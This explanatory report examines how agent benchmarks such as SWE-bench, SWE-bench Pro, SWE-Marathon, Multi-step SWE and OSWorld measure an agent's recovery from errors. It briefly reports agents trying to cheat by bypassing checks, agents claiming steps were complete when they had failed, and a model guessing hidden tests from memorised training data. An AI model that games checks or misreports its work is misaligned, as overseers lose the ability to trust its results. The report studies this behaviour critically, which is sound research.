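# What SWE-bench, OSWorld and terminal benchmarks test about error recovery

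## Agent benchmarks and the kinds of error an agent can recover from

An agent benchmark tests an AI system on tasks that require taking actions. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, works inside a software environment, issuing commands or mouse clicks for tens or hundreds of steps. Its grade depends mainly on the state in which it leaves that environment. Most older tests of language models grade answers to questions instead. SWE-bench (repairing software projects), OSWorld (tasks on a desktop computer) and Terminal-Bench (tasks on the command line) are among the best-known agent benchmarks.

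Mistakes are hard to avoid in runs of that length, and a wrong edit at step 5 can spoil all the work built on it by step 50. How well do scores on these suites measure an agent's ability to recover from errors? And do suites with fixed, familiar rules leave part of that ability untested, because agents seldom have to revise their understanding of the environment?

### The parts of a benchmark

In a hypothetical task, a company's web server does not start. The agent gets a command line on the machine and is told to make the server deliver the company's page on port 8080 (a numbered address at which a program receives connections), make sure the server restarts after a reboot, and leave the other programs running.

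*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) represents a task of this sort as a triple (l, s₀, C), where l is the instruction, s₀ the starting state and C the list of grading criteria. The state is everything on the machine that persists from one step to the next, and its contents depend on the work. In *AGIBenchmark* (2026), a suite that covers several lines of business, the state holds bookings for a travel task and a ledger for a finance task.

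From the starting state a loop begins. The agent receives an observation, chooses an action, and the environment moves to a new state. In Hu and colleagues' notation:

sᵢ = T(sᵢ₋₁, aᵢ) and oᵢ = Ω(sᵢ₋₁)

Here aᵢ is the action at step i, T is the transition rule, and Ω maps the state to the observation oᵢ that the agent sees before it acts. T contains the *mechanics* of the environment, the rules by which it responds to actions. For example, restarting a web server might make it reread its settings file. Ω reveals only part of the state. A terminal shows the output of the last command but not everything on the disk, so a command can damage a file without printing anything.

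Hu and colleagues switch off automatic updates and background notifications so that the same actions from the same starting state always lead to the same end state. Otherwise, two agents might not face the same task. Switching them off also removes one common reason that software's mechanics change in ordinary use.

If the agent doesn't stop on its own, the loop ends when it reaches a budget limit. *Setting Limits*, part of the manual for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, Inspect, describes limits on clock time, working time, messages, turns, money and tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write). A run that hits a limit still goes to the grader, which nearly always marks it as incorrect. Every command that the agent uses to repair an error counts toward the same limits, so even a successful recovery leaves less of the budget for the rest of the task.

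The grader usually examines the final state, and sometimes the record of the run as well. The state matters because an agent can write that it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation, as Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains. Criteria may carry different weights. For example, the server task might have three criteria: the page appears on port 8080 (weight 2), it still appears after a reboot (weight 1), and the program that compiles the company's sales reports is still running (weight 1). An agent that met the first two criteria but stopped the sales program would score (2 + 1) / 4 = 0.75. The run would still count as a failure under Hu and colleagues' rule, which requires the agent to meet every criterion.

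An *agent* is a language model that acts repeatedly in an environment and sees the result of each action. The *harness* is the software around the model that assembles its input, runs its actions and enforces the budget. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) excludes the harness from its definition of an agent, while *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus its harness. Under either definition, a benchmark score measures the model and harness together, so a different harness around the same model may produce a different score.

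The *trajectory* is the full record of an agent's actions and observations in one run. A run has a *clean start* if it begins from a prepared environment that contains none of the agent's own mistakes. Runs in the mainstream suites begin this way. The broken web server is a clean start because the agent did not cause the defect it has to fix.

### Three measures of length

Researchers describe these tasks as long, but they measure length in steps, running time or human working time, and a task that is long by one measure can be short by another. A skilled administrator might need forty minutes for the web server task. An agent might finish it in three minutes with twenty-five commands, or make mistakes and use ninety.

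Chen and colleagues define a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions or actions it requires. Wang and colleagues distinguish this required length from the length of a particular run, and note that repeated failures can stretch a task of twenty operations to eighty. A long trajectory may therefore mean that the agent struggled with an easy task. Step counts also depend on the unit. In Inspect, a turn is one call to the model, whereas the message count also includes the instruction and every tool result, so a limit of 100 turns and a limit of 100 messages allow very different amounts of work.

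Running time depends on more than the task. A model provider may be slow, or a command may spend twenty minutes compiling a program while the agent does nothing. Inspect's working time is meant to correct for some of this by excluding time a run spends waiting for shared resources or retrying model requests.

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human expert. METR warns against reading this figure as the time an AI can work alone, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as a thousand one-hour tasks, not a single thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could share them out. METR's example of a truly long task is debugging a complex system, where each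 fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

Wang and colleagues call a task *long-horizon* when its outcome depends materially on retaining state, maintaining dependencies or recovering over repeated interactions. This definition suits the study of recovery better than any threshold in steps or minutes. It also separates a task's horizon from the model's context length, the amount of text the model can take in at once. Chen and colleagues point out that an agent can complete a long-horizon task with a short context if its harness summarises or discards old material, though this may lose information the agent needs later.

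### Four things that can go wrong

A *signalled error* is a mistake that the environment reports at once. For example, if the agent mistypes the path of the server's settings file, the terminal prints "No such file or directory", and the agent only has to correct the path. An error code does not always mean the agent made a mistake, though. When the search command grep finds no match, it returns a non-zero code, which usually indicates failure, but the agent may have wanted to confirm that there was no match.

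A *latent error* produces no immediate warning. For example, the agent edits an old backup of the settings file instead of the current one, and the edit saves normally. Thirty commands later, the company's page still does not appear and the agent is searching the firewall for a blocked port. Some latent errors never surface during the run. If the agent had stopped the sales-report program to free memory, it would see a healthy web server and have no reason to look further. Harnesses can make latent errors harder to find. Hu and colleagues note that most harnesses for desktop agents pass on only the most recent screenshots. The evidence of a mistake can therefore drop out of the model's view while its effects stay on the disk.

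An *external fault* is a failure that the environment causes even though the agent's action was correct. For example, the agent issues the right command to install a web server module, but the download site does not respond in time. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, distinguish transient faults, which a retry overcomes, from permanent ones, which require another route or, if there is none, an orderly stop. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) gives a refused permission as a case that the agent cannot fix, where the correct action is to stop and tell the user.

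External faults can also occur without an error message. For example, a status page may show yesterday's stored reading in the same format as today's. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, calls faults with an explicit error message loud and those without one quiet. Zhu and colleagues call them explicit and implicit.

A *rule change* alters how the environment works, so that something the agent's actions and written reasoning take for granted stops being true. Early in the run, the agent edits the settings file, restarts the server and sees that the new settings have taken effect. Then a scheduled update installs a new version of the server, which keeps the old settings on restart and reads the file only when given a separate reload command. The agent's next edit has no effect, although the restart command still reports success. Repeating the restart, which would have been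 sensible after a timeout, doesn't help here.

External faults and rule changes are not sharply distinct. If the download site has closed for good, the fault is permanent, but the closure also slightly changes which actions work. Kraishan's tests include a call that fails as if one of its parameters had been renamed. This looks like a rule change, but the fault happens only once and later calls succeed with the old name, so it is an external fault.

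In 2004, *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, made a similar distinction for computer systems. It defined an error as detected if a message or signal indicates its presence, and as latent if it is present but undetected. It also distinguished three terms that agent research often conflates. A fault is the cause of an error, an error is the part of the system's state that is wrong as a result, and a failure occurs when the service departs from what it should be. Wang and colleagues apply these terms to agents. Strictly speaking, the agent's decision to edit the backup file is a fault and the unchanged settings are the error. The terms "signalled error" and "latent error" follow a looser usage, in which the mistaken action is also called an error.

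### The stages of recovery

Recovery means noticing that something has gone wrong, finding the cause and still reaching the goal. In the backup file example, the agent first has to recognize that the page is missing because of an error, not a slow start. It then has to find the cause, which occurred thirty commands earlier and has nothing to do with the firewall. To fix the problem, it must make the change in the right file and close any firewall ports it opened while pursuing the wrong cause. It must then finish the rest of the job within its remaining budget.

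Researchers divide this sequence slightly differently. Hu and colleagues separate detecting an error, localising it and repairing the state. Kraishan separates noticing, choosing a different course and reaching the goal, because an agent that never noticed a problem needs a different remedy from one that noticed it but found no way around it. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, count an error as recovered once the agent has resolved it locally, whether or not the whole task later succeeds. They also allow for recovery without any visible sign that the agent noticed the error. In their example, an agent keeps switching between two product pages although it already knows which product fits the budget, then picks the right one without anything in the trajectory showing that it recognised the loop.

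An agent can also see errors where there are none. If it treats every slow response as a failure, it will use up its budget on parts of the machine that were working. Once it finds a real error, it has two basic ways to repair it. It can restore settings saved before the mistake, which Avižienis and colleagues call rollback, or bring the server into a new state that works, which they call rollforward.

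The four kinds of trouble are difficult at different stages of recovery. A signalled error is fairly easy to notice because the environment reports it. A latent error is hard to notice and then hard to trace. To diagnose an external fault, the agent has to recognise that its action was right, even though the failure has just given it reason to doubt that. After a rule change, the agent has to correct its own belief as well as the state of the machine, preferably without discarding what else it has learned about the environment.

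Diagnosis is difficult because one symptom can have several causes. If the old page appears after the agent restarts the server, the agent may have edited the wrong file, a cache may have served an outdated copy, or the update may have changed what a restart does. Checking the file's path, requesting the page again and trying the reload command would distinguish these causes, but the agent will only run all three checks if it considers more than one explanation. Toh, Majumder and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *ScrambleToolBench* that reliable tool use requires an agent to tell passing noise from a structural change in the environment.

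### Wrong beliefs about rules that never change

An agent may have to revise its beliefs even when the mechanics stay fixed. If the newer version of the server had been on the machine from the beginning and no update ever ran, a model trained on text about many servers that reread their settings on a restart might well assume that this one does too. Its edits would have no effect, just as they had none after the update, and the agent would still have to give up its belief about the restart command and discover the reload command.

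Toh and colleagues criticise existing suites for assuming that environments stay structurally stable, but the illustration of their own test shows an agent revising a wrong assumption before any rule has changed. In the first task, the agent supposes that a command with the uninformative name fn_d588 reads files. After receiving an error, it drops the idea and tries another command, which reveals the clue it needs.

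The two situations still differ in the evidence available to the agent. When the rules are fixed, anything the agent has correctly learned about a command stays true for the rest of the run, so it can rely on what it finds in its earlier trajectory. After a rule change, the early, successful restart is misleading, and an agent that trusts its own record will be slower to find the cause. In a suite with fixed rules, how often an agent needs to revise its beliefs depends on how much the tools differ from what the model learned in training.

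## How SWE-bench and its successors set and grade software tasks

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) draws its 2,294 tasks from twelve popular Python projects on GitHub, a website where programmers store code and discuss changes to it. A user opens an issue to report a bug or request a feature. A contributor may then submit a pull request (a proposed change to the code), which the project's maintainers merge if they accept it. Each task starts from the version of a project just before a merged pull request that resolved an issue, and the agent has to resolve the same issue itself.

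### One task from issue to grade

Jimenez and colleagues started from about 90,000 pull requests and selected merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. They then ran the tests with and without the rest of the change, and kept only candidates in which at least one test went from failing to passing. These *fail-to-pass* tests later show whether an agent has resolved the issue, while regression tests, which pass both before and after the human change, show whether it has broken something else.

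One task comes from Sphinx, a program that turns comments in code into documentation. According to the issue, a Sphinx extension formats the keyword "Other Parameters" wrongly when a setting named napoleon_use_param is on. The issue includes an example that reproduces the problem and a snippet of the source code that the person who filed it suspects is the cause.

Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a current run, in which the agent works in a container. This is an isolated Linux system that holds the old version of the project and the software the project depends on. The container has no network access, and Epoch AI deletes all version history dated after the issue because it contains the human fix. The agent has a command line and tools for viewing and editing files. It takes one action at a time, and after each one it sees the output and a reminder of how many tokens it has left.

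In the Sphinx task, an agent might search the code for "Other Parameters", find the function that handles it, and compare it with the function for ordinary parameters, which already checks the setting. Nearly all the agent's feedback comes from commands it chooses to run. A search returns matching lines, and a wrong path or a syntax error produces an error message. The agent can also run the issue's example, the project's existing tests or new tests of its own. It never sees the tests that came with the pull request, or its results on them.

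When the agent stops, the grader runs those hidden tests on the agent's version of the code. If F is the set of fail-to-pass tests and P the set of regression tests, then:

resolved = 1 if every test in F ∪ P passes, and 0 otherwise

In 60% of the tasks, a single test checks whether the issue is fixed. A median of 51 further tests per task check that older features still work. A patch that fails any of these tests scores zero, and the benchmark score is the percentage of tasks resolved. The grade does not depend on the agent's commands, its reasoning or its own tests, so a fix that took four failed edits gets the same score as one that worked at the first attempt.

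### Errors that can occur in a run

Jimenez and colleagues gave the Sphinx task to SWE-Llama, a model they had trained for this kind of work. It edited the right function but made it behave as if the setting were always on. A hidden test that switches the setting off exposed the mistake. An agent today could make the same mistake without any warning, because the issue concerns the case where the setting is on, and that case would now look right. Unless an existing test covered the other case, the error would stay latent until the agent thought to run the example with the setting off, which takes one command.

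A wrong diagnosis can stay latent in the same way. An agent might change the line that prints a wrong value but not the calculation that produced it. The symptom in the issue disappears, which seems to confirm the diagnosis, but other parts of the program still use the wrong value. Failed edits, bad paths and failing tests, by contrast, are signalled errors, and the agent can usually respond to them on its next turn.

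External faults are rare by design. The software a task needs is already in the container, so no download can time out. Epoch AI also leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that do not run reliably on its machines, for example because their tests need a network connection. This is reasonable, since an agent shouldn't lose marks for a broken test set-up, but it also removes cases in which an agent would have to work out whether its patch or the environment was at fault.

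Rule changes are even rarer. Nothing in the container updates itself, so commands work the same way throughout the run. The agent's edits change the project's behaviour, but the agent can look them up. The agent may start with a wrong belief. For example, it may remember a function that was added to Django, a toolkit for building websites, after the version in the container. Python raises an error as soon as the agent's code calls that function.

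### From 2% to 97%

The first SWE-bench scores do not measure error recovery, because the models had no chance to recover. Jimenez and colleagues gave each model the issue and some files picked by a search algorithm, and the model had to answer with a complete patch. The best model in 2023, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks, and only 43% of its patches could be applied to the code. An agent working in a loop would see that a patch had failed to apply and could correct it, but in the original set-up the failure ended the attempt. Part of the later rise in scores therefore probably came from giving models a loop, not just from better models.

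In 2024, OpenAI and a group of software engineers reviewed 1,699 of the tasks and selected 500 that seemed to have clear descriptions and fair tests. Scores on this subset, SWE-bench Verified, became standard in announcements of new models. As of 1 September 2026, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard ranks Claude Opus 5 first with 97.0%, followed by DeepSeek V4 Pro with 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol with 96.2%. All three ran in mini-SWE-agent, a simple harness that the SWE-bench team also uses for its default comparison. Vals AI no longer runs new models on the suite because scores are so close to the maximum.

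OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores in February. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently over 64 runs. Experienced engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution need not share. For example, one task is to make the code checker pylint show type hints in its diagrams. The hidden tests import a function named get_annotation, which the issue never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior that the description didn't mention. One task from the mathematics library SymPy describes a single bug, but its tests check the fixes for three.

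The audit also found that some of the tasks were in models' training data. From a short hint, GPT-5.2 reproduced the human fix for a Django task. The tests for another Django task depend on a parameter called edit_only that the description doesn't explicitly require. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that the parameter might have been added around version 4.1, and that hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

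Both problems distort the evidence about recovery. If a correct fix fails because of a function name, the agent couldn't have detected the problem from any feedback in the container, so the result is not a failure to recover. A model that has memorized the fix doesn't have to find the cause of the bug, so it avoids mistakes it might have had to recover from.

The flawed tasks also make the newest scores hard to interpret. There are about 82 of them (59.4% of 138), or 16.4% of the suite, so an agent that solved every other task and none of these would score 83.6%. A score of 97% means 485 solved tasks, at least 67 of them among the 82, assuming that Vals AI used the same tests. Newer models may remember more of the fixes or guess better what the test-writers wanted, and OpenAI's reviewers may have judged some tasks too harshly. Better error recovery would explain little of the high score,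 since an agent cannot respond to a requirement that nothing in its environment reveals.

Hidden tests can be too lenient as well as too strict. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed patches that the automated grader had marked correct, and would not have merged many of them. Maintainers may refuse a patch for its style, so a refusal does not always mean the tests missed an error.

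### Longer tasks

After the first audit, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has 1,865 tasks from public and private projects. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a median run length of 583 steps for Pro and 187 for SWE-bench. A longer run leaves more time for an early mistake to affect later work, but Pro keeps the single request, the clean start and the pass-or-fail grade from hidden tests.

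On the 731 public tasks, the pass rate of leading models rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. Some tasks had the familiar faults of overly strict tests or incomplete descriptions. Others had tests that check too little, so an incomplete fix passes. For 9.4% of the tasks, this was the label that human reviewers chose most often. If the agent misses a latent error in such a task, the grader may miss it too and count the run as a success.

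In SWE-Marathon, Desai and colleagues set 20 much longer tasks, such as writing a C compiler in Rust or building a working copy of the chat service Slack. They estimate that each would take a human expert 40 to 400 hours. Agents get 2 to 10 hours and take a median of 2,347 steps. Each run still has a clean start, but after the first few hundred steps the agent is working mostly on its own code, including any mistakes.

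Most of the tasks come with visible checks that the agent may run at any time, while stricter hidden checks decide the grade. The visible checks signal some errors that would otherwise stay latent. Desai and colleagues provide them because a completely hidden test suite would require very detailed instructions and engineers normally have such feedback.

In 1,300 runs, none of the 13 combinations of model and harness solved more than 30% of the tasks. The models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, date from the first half of 2026, and newer ones may do better. Desai and colleagues had GPT-5.5 classify 526 failures from a subset of the runs. In 41.6% the agent submitted code that did not work, and in 31.4% it ran out of time. In 15.4% it tried to cheat, for instance by bypassing the checks. In most of the rest, it stopped too early.

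The classifier flagged signs of inadequate checking in 524 of the 526 failures, which suggests that better tests during the run might have exposed the defect. Noticing errors would then be a larger problem than repairing them. But the classifier was given the results of the hidden checks, and a missing test is much easier to identify when you already know what went wrong.

Some agents got stuck instead. In one run, the agent made the same tool call 877 times in a row. With the Claude Code harness, the pass rate fell from 41.9% to 3.2% as the longest series of identical calls grew. Repetition may have caused some of these failures, but a hard task could also cause both the repetition and the failure.

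### Building on the agent's own code

Some newer tests give the agent a sequence of requests instead of one longer task. *StaminaBench* (Sobal, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has an agent write a small web server program and then modify it over 100 rounds, with five changes per round, such as renaming a field or adding a new type of record. The benchmark tests the program over the network after each round, and a scenario ends at the first failure that the agent doesn't repair.

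Sobal and colleagues vary what the agent learns about a failure. The table gives the average number of rounds that two models completed in the OpenCode harness. In the second and third conditions, the agent could retry each round twice.

| Model | No feedback and no retries | Told only that tests failed | Detailed error messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 4.5 | 10.7 | 57.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 1.1 | 2.8 | 39.4 |

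An agent told only that it failed does not have to notice the error, but it still has to find the cause. For both models, this helped much less than a message that identified the failed check. Both conditions allowed the same number of retries, so retries alone cannot explain the difference between the last two columns. So these models could often repair an error once they knew where to look, but had trouble finding it otherwise. Sobal and colleagues tested only open-weight models (models that anyone can download) because they could not afford a full comparison with the strongest commercial ones.

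The number of rounds completed also depended on the harness. With detailed messages, GLM-5 completed 57.0 rounds in OpenCode but 15.1 in a version of mini-SWE-agent. Some agents accidentally ended their own runs by using pkill, a command that stops programs by name, with a pattern so broad that it also stopped their harness.

*EvoCode-Bench* (2026) likewise keeps the same files and agent session across several rounds, and gives the next request only after the agent passes the current round. Its main score therefore measures how far an agent gets before it fails, but not how it would have coped afterwards.

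*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) lets the agent continue after a failure. Its suite has 69 tasks of 5 to 15 steps, and each step is a request with its own time limit of two to four hours. In one task, the agent writes an interpreter for the programming language Lua 5.1 and then upgrades it version by version to Lua 5.5. Every step starts from the files the agent left after the previous step. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 56.8% of the steps, but it passed every step of a task in 18.5% of its runs.

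Across all nine models, agents passed 70.2% of the steps that followed a passed step and 14.1% of those that followed a failed one. Most of the hidden checks retest earlier features, so after a failure the agent usually has to find and repair its old mistake as well as do the new work. The 14.1% is therefore the closest any of these suites comes to a recovery rate, but it is rough. Weak models and hard tasks produce consecutive failures even when no mistake carries over, and an agent can pass without repairing anything if the checks do not cover earlier features. Starting the same step from correct code would help separate these effects, but Zeng and colleagues leave that comparison to future work.

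Only 12% of failed steps ended within five minutes of the time limit. In 52%, the agent said in its final report that the step was complete and named no problem. In another 26%, the agent listed failing checks or missing features but stopped anyway, with a median of 66 minutes left.

Other agents saw evidence of a mistake and dismissed it. In a task on software for three-dimensional scans, an agent's program returned "not a number" where the documentation specifies 0. The agent accepted this because the code from the previous release did the same, and it stopped with more than three hours left. Agents also tended to test their code against their own reading of the specification, so their tests could pass even when they had misread it. Successful runs of the same steps more often used an independent standard. For example, one agent built a public test suite for the encryption protocol TLS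 and fixed the bugs it revealed.

Upgrading Lua changes the task's requirements but not the rules of the agent's environment. Arithmetic that was correct in version 5.2 gives a different result in 5.3, but the agent's tools work as before. The instruction names the new version and supplies its specification, so the agent has to revise its code but doesn't have to discover that an old belief has become false. Upgrades are still the hardest kind of task in the suite, with only 2.9% of runs passing every step.

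People can also change the requirements during a session. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) compares two versions of the same tasks, one with a complete description and one in which a user reveals the requirements one at a time. The best models solved roughly 50% of the complete versions and 25–27% of the gradual ones. Much of the extra work is adapting code that was right for the earlier request, so the drop is only indirect evidence about error recovery. *SWE-Together* (2026) tests recovery more directly by simulating the corrections that users made in recorded coding sessions. A user's correction signals an error, as an error message does, but it may be vaguer. SWE-bench has no equivalent, because its request stays the same throughout the run.

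### Grading whether a maintainer would accept the patch

FrontierCode changes the grading more than the task. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, describe it in *Introducing FrontierCode*. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote the tasks and the criteria a patch must meet before they would merge it. A patch that misses any essential criterion scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets, including ones for readability and style. To avoid failures like the one over get_annotation, a language model can adapt the hidden tests to the names the agent chose.

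Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) has stricter criteria and larger tasks than version 1.1, and its reference solutions change 89% more lines. When Cognition released it in October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. Grok 4.7 scored 28.6% and Gemini 4 Argon 26.3%. These figures are averages of weighted scores, so they are not directly comparable with SWE-bench's percentages of solved tasks.

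Two of FrontierCode's methods are relevant to error recovery, although the grade depends only on what the agent submits. One runs the agent's tests on the original, broken code, where they must fail. An agent that has misunderstood the bug may well write tests that pass on that code, so the check gives some evidence of whether the agent diagnosed the bug correctly.

The other method checks the scope of the patch, for example which files it changes and how many lines. Suppose an agent edits three files based on a wrong diagnosis and then finds the real cause in a fourth. On SWE-bench, it can leave the useless edits in place as long as they break no test, but under a scope check it may have to undo them.

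## How OSWorld tests agents on a desktop computer

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an agent a whole desktop computer to operate. Its 369 tasks run on Ubuntu, a version of Linux, and use everyday programs such as the browser Chrome, the office suite LibreOffice and the image editor GIMP. A desktop agent often has to judge from a picture of the screen whether its last action worked, whereas a coding agent mostly reads the text that its commands print.

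### One task from snapshot to grade

In one task, the user has downloaded an episode of Friends to practise listening. The agent has to remove the subtitles from the video and save them as subtitles.srt in the same folder.

Each run takes place in a virtual machine, a computer that exists only as software on another computer. OSWorld starts the virtual machine from a snapshot, a stored copy of its complete state. OSWorld then follows the task's configuration file, which may include instructions to download files, open programs or resize windows.

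The agent receives a screenshot and replies with one or more lines of Python code, such as click(300, 540). OSWorld runs the code in the virtual machine to move the mouse or press keys, then returns a new screenshot. In some set-ups the agent also gets the accessibility tree, a text description of the buttons, labels and other items on the screen. Special actions let the agent wait, declare the task finished or declare it impossible. Declaring the task impossible is the right answer in 30 tasks, which ask for features that the software has dropped or never had.

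One agent solved the subtitle task by placing the media player VLC next to a terminal and running the video tool ffmpeg twice, once to take the subtitles out of the video and once to save them as a file.

Suppose an agent tries to click the terminal icon but hits the one beside it. The next screenshot shows a file manager instead of a command line. No error message appears, but any agent that can read the screenshot can detect the mistake as it would a signalled error. It can then close the window and click again.

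Now suppose the terminal is open in the home folder while the video is on the desktop. The agent tells ffmpeg to write subtitles.srt without naming a folder, so the file ends up in the home folder. Ffmpeg reports success, and the screen looks almost the same as it would after the right command. This error is latent. Listing the video's folder would reveal it, but nothing on the screen gives the agent a reason to do so.

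When the agent declares the task finished, OSWorld copies the relevant files or settings out of the virtual machine and runs a script on them. Xie and colleagues wrote 134 evaluation functions. One, for example, checks whether the browser still has Amazon's cookies. A script that looked for subtitles.srt next to the video would find nothing and give the agent no credit.

### How the set-up affects the need for recovery

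The snapshot prevents mistakes from carrying over between runs. If one agent deletes the video, the next agent still finds it in place. This makes comparisons fair, but an agent never has to deal with the results of its own earlier sessions. Because users often want help in the middle of their work, Xie and colleagues set up many tasks with documents or programs already open. These starting states still contain no earlier mistakes, although some newer tests use OSWorld tasks to start agents in runs that have already gone wrong.

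The agent has no action that restores the snapshot. If it deletes the video halfway through a run, it has to get the file back by some other means or fail.

In the 2024 experiments, the model received only its three most recent observations and actions, which made latent errors harder to trace. An agent that saved the subtitles in the wrong folder at step 4 might have no record at step 8 of the command it typed, unless the terminal still showed it. On a tenth of the tasks, Xie and colleagues varied how much history the model GPT-4V received. More history helped when the screenshots came with numbered boxes and a text list of the items on the screen, but it made no difference with plain screenshots, probably because the model could extract little from old images. Current models read images much better, so the result for plain screenshots may no longer hold.

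A limit of 15 steps left agents little room to correct mistakes. If a task needs ten correct actions, and each wrong click uses one step plus another to undo it, the agent can make at most two wrong clicks and still finish.

Because OSWorld's scripts check the end state, an agent needs to recover from a mistake only when it affects something the script inspects. Opening the wrong program uses up a couple of steps, but saving to the wrong folder can make the agent fail the task. If the agent also changed VLC's settings, the script might well not detect it. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that their scripts do little to check for unnecessary damage. OSWorld can also repair some mistakes itself. In certain tasks it saves open files before grading, so an agent that forgot to save its work might still pass.

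### From 12% to 86%

The best model in 2024, GPT-4, completed 12.24% of the tasks using only the accessibility tree. No model that relied on plain screenshots exceeded 5.8%. Computer science students who had not used the software before completed 72.36%, taking a median of just under two minutes per task.

The main difficulty was clicking in the right place, which agents failed to do in more than 75% of a sample of 550 failures. Some agents missed, adjusted their aim and missed again until they ran out of steps. Others opened a window by accident and could not get back. The first group detected the mistake but could not correct it, so their failures reflect poor mouse control more than poor error diagnosis.

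Agents also coped badly with on-screen disorder they had not caused. Xie and colleagues took 28 tasks on which GPT-4V did fairly well and moved the windows, shrank them or covered them with other programs. Its success rate fell by about 60–80%. Maximising a window would often have solved the problem, but the agent rarely managed it.

Flaws in OSWorld itself caused some failures. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes how the University of Hong Kong group behind OSWorld, with outside help, worked through about 300 reported problems. Many came from tasks on live websites. Some sites had started blocking automated visitors or requiring them to prove they were human. Others had changed their layout, and the connection-testing site speedtest.net had removed the export function that one task required.

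Other tasks started in the wrong state. In one, the agent had to insert an image at the user's cursor, which the setup placed on the ninth line by pressing the down key eight times. If LibreOffice had not finished loading, the cursor ended up somewhere else. Some graders also rejected correct work. For example, when a task asked for double spacing in the first two paragraphs, an agent could reasonably change the blank line between them or leave it alone.

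XLANG Lab mostly changed the graders rather than the tasks, to keep old and new scores comparable. It also replaced some websites and made the set-up wait for programs to load. XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* page warns that eight tasks that use Google Drive can still fail during set-up, so some published scores cover only the other 361 tasks.

These repairs removed many external faults, as the set-up of SWE-bench does. Website redesigns are one of the few cases in which the mechanics of an OSWorld task changed, but they happened between runs, not during one. An agent that remembered the old layout would start with a wrong belief and could correct it by looking at the page. Often the grading script, not the agent, depended on the old design.

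When the repaired version of OSWorld came out in July 2025, the best agent scored 60.76%, and XLANG Lab listed robust error recovery among the remaining challenges. By August 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 86.0% and the best agent system 90.2%, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, which copies the official results. Both scores are above the human score, but the people tested were new to the software and worked on the unrepaired tasks.

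Part of the rise may come from higher step limits. Claude Fable 5 could take up to 100 steps, and in 2025 OpenAI's o3 score rose from 9.1% to 23.0% as its step limit increased. Extra steps give an agent time to correct mistakes, but they also help an agent that is just slow.

### Longer tasks in OSWorld 2.0

XLANG Lab released a much harder successor to OSWorld on 26 June 2026. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours each, as Yuan, Zhou and colleagues report in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026). Claude Opus 4.7 made an average of 318 tool calls per task, compared with about 30 steps in the original benchmark.

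In one task, the agent has to claim back the costs of a conference and a talk. It reads the university's rules, finds the receipts in an email inbox and checks them against bank transactions. The form also requires an employee number, which appears only in an earlier claim. One agent worked on this for 493 steps and submitted the form, but the claim gave the wrong location for the daily allowance and some images were missing from its attachments. The website accepted the form and issued a report number without flagging these errors.

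The email, bank and expense sites are among 31 websites that XLANG Lab hosts itself. Hosting them avoids the problems that spoiled tasks in the original benchmark, where websites were redesigned or blocked visitors. The sites also work the same way throughout a release. The benchmark can set each site's data at the start of a run and read it at the end.

The grader compares the final state with an average of 27 checkpoints per task. If sᵢ is the weighted share of checkpoints that the agent meets in task i, there are two ways to combine the results:

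strict score = (number of tasks with sᵢ = 1) / 108

partial score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₀₈) / 108

The expense claim earned 0.76, which counts towards the partial score but adds nothing to the strict one. Partial credit gives more information than a pass or fail, but it is still based on the final state, so a missed checkpoint does not show whether the agent never did that part of the work, did it wrongly, or did it correctly and later spoiled it.

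At launch, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best strict score, 20.6%, and a partial score of 54.8%. Success fell sharply on longer tasks. GPT-5.5 fully completed 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes and none of the 17 that take more than 163 minutes. But longer tasks probably also have more requirements to meet, so this drop is only weak evidence about error recovery.

Much higher figures appeared in August 2026, of 62.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and about 73% for Sai, an agent from the company Simular. Both are partial scores, so the comparable launch figure is 54.8%, not 20.6%. GPT-5.6 Sol's score comes from the *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard of Snorkel AI, a company that helped to develop the benchmark. The leaderboard also gives it a strict score of 27.3%. Steel.dev, a site that tracks published results, lists both of Sai's scores.

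| System | Strict score | Partial score | Listed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | Yuan and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% | Snorkel AI |
| Simular Sai | 28.3% | 73.0% | Steel.dev |
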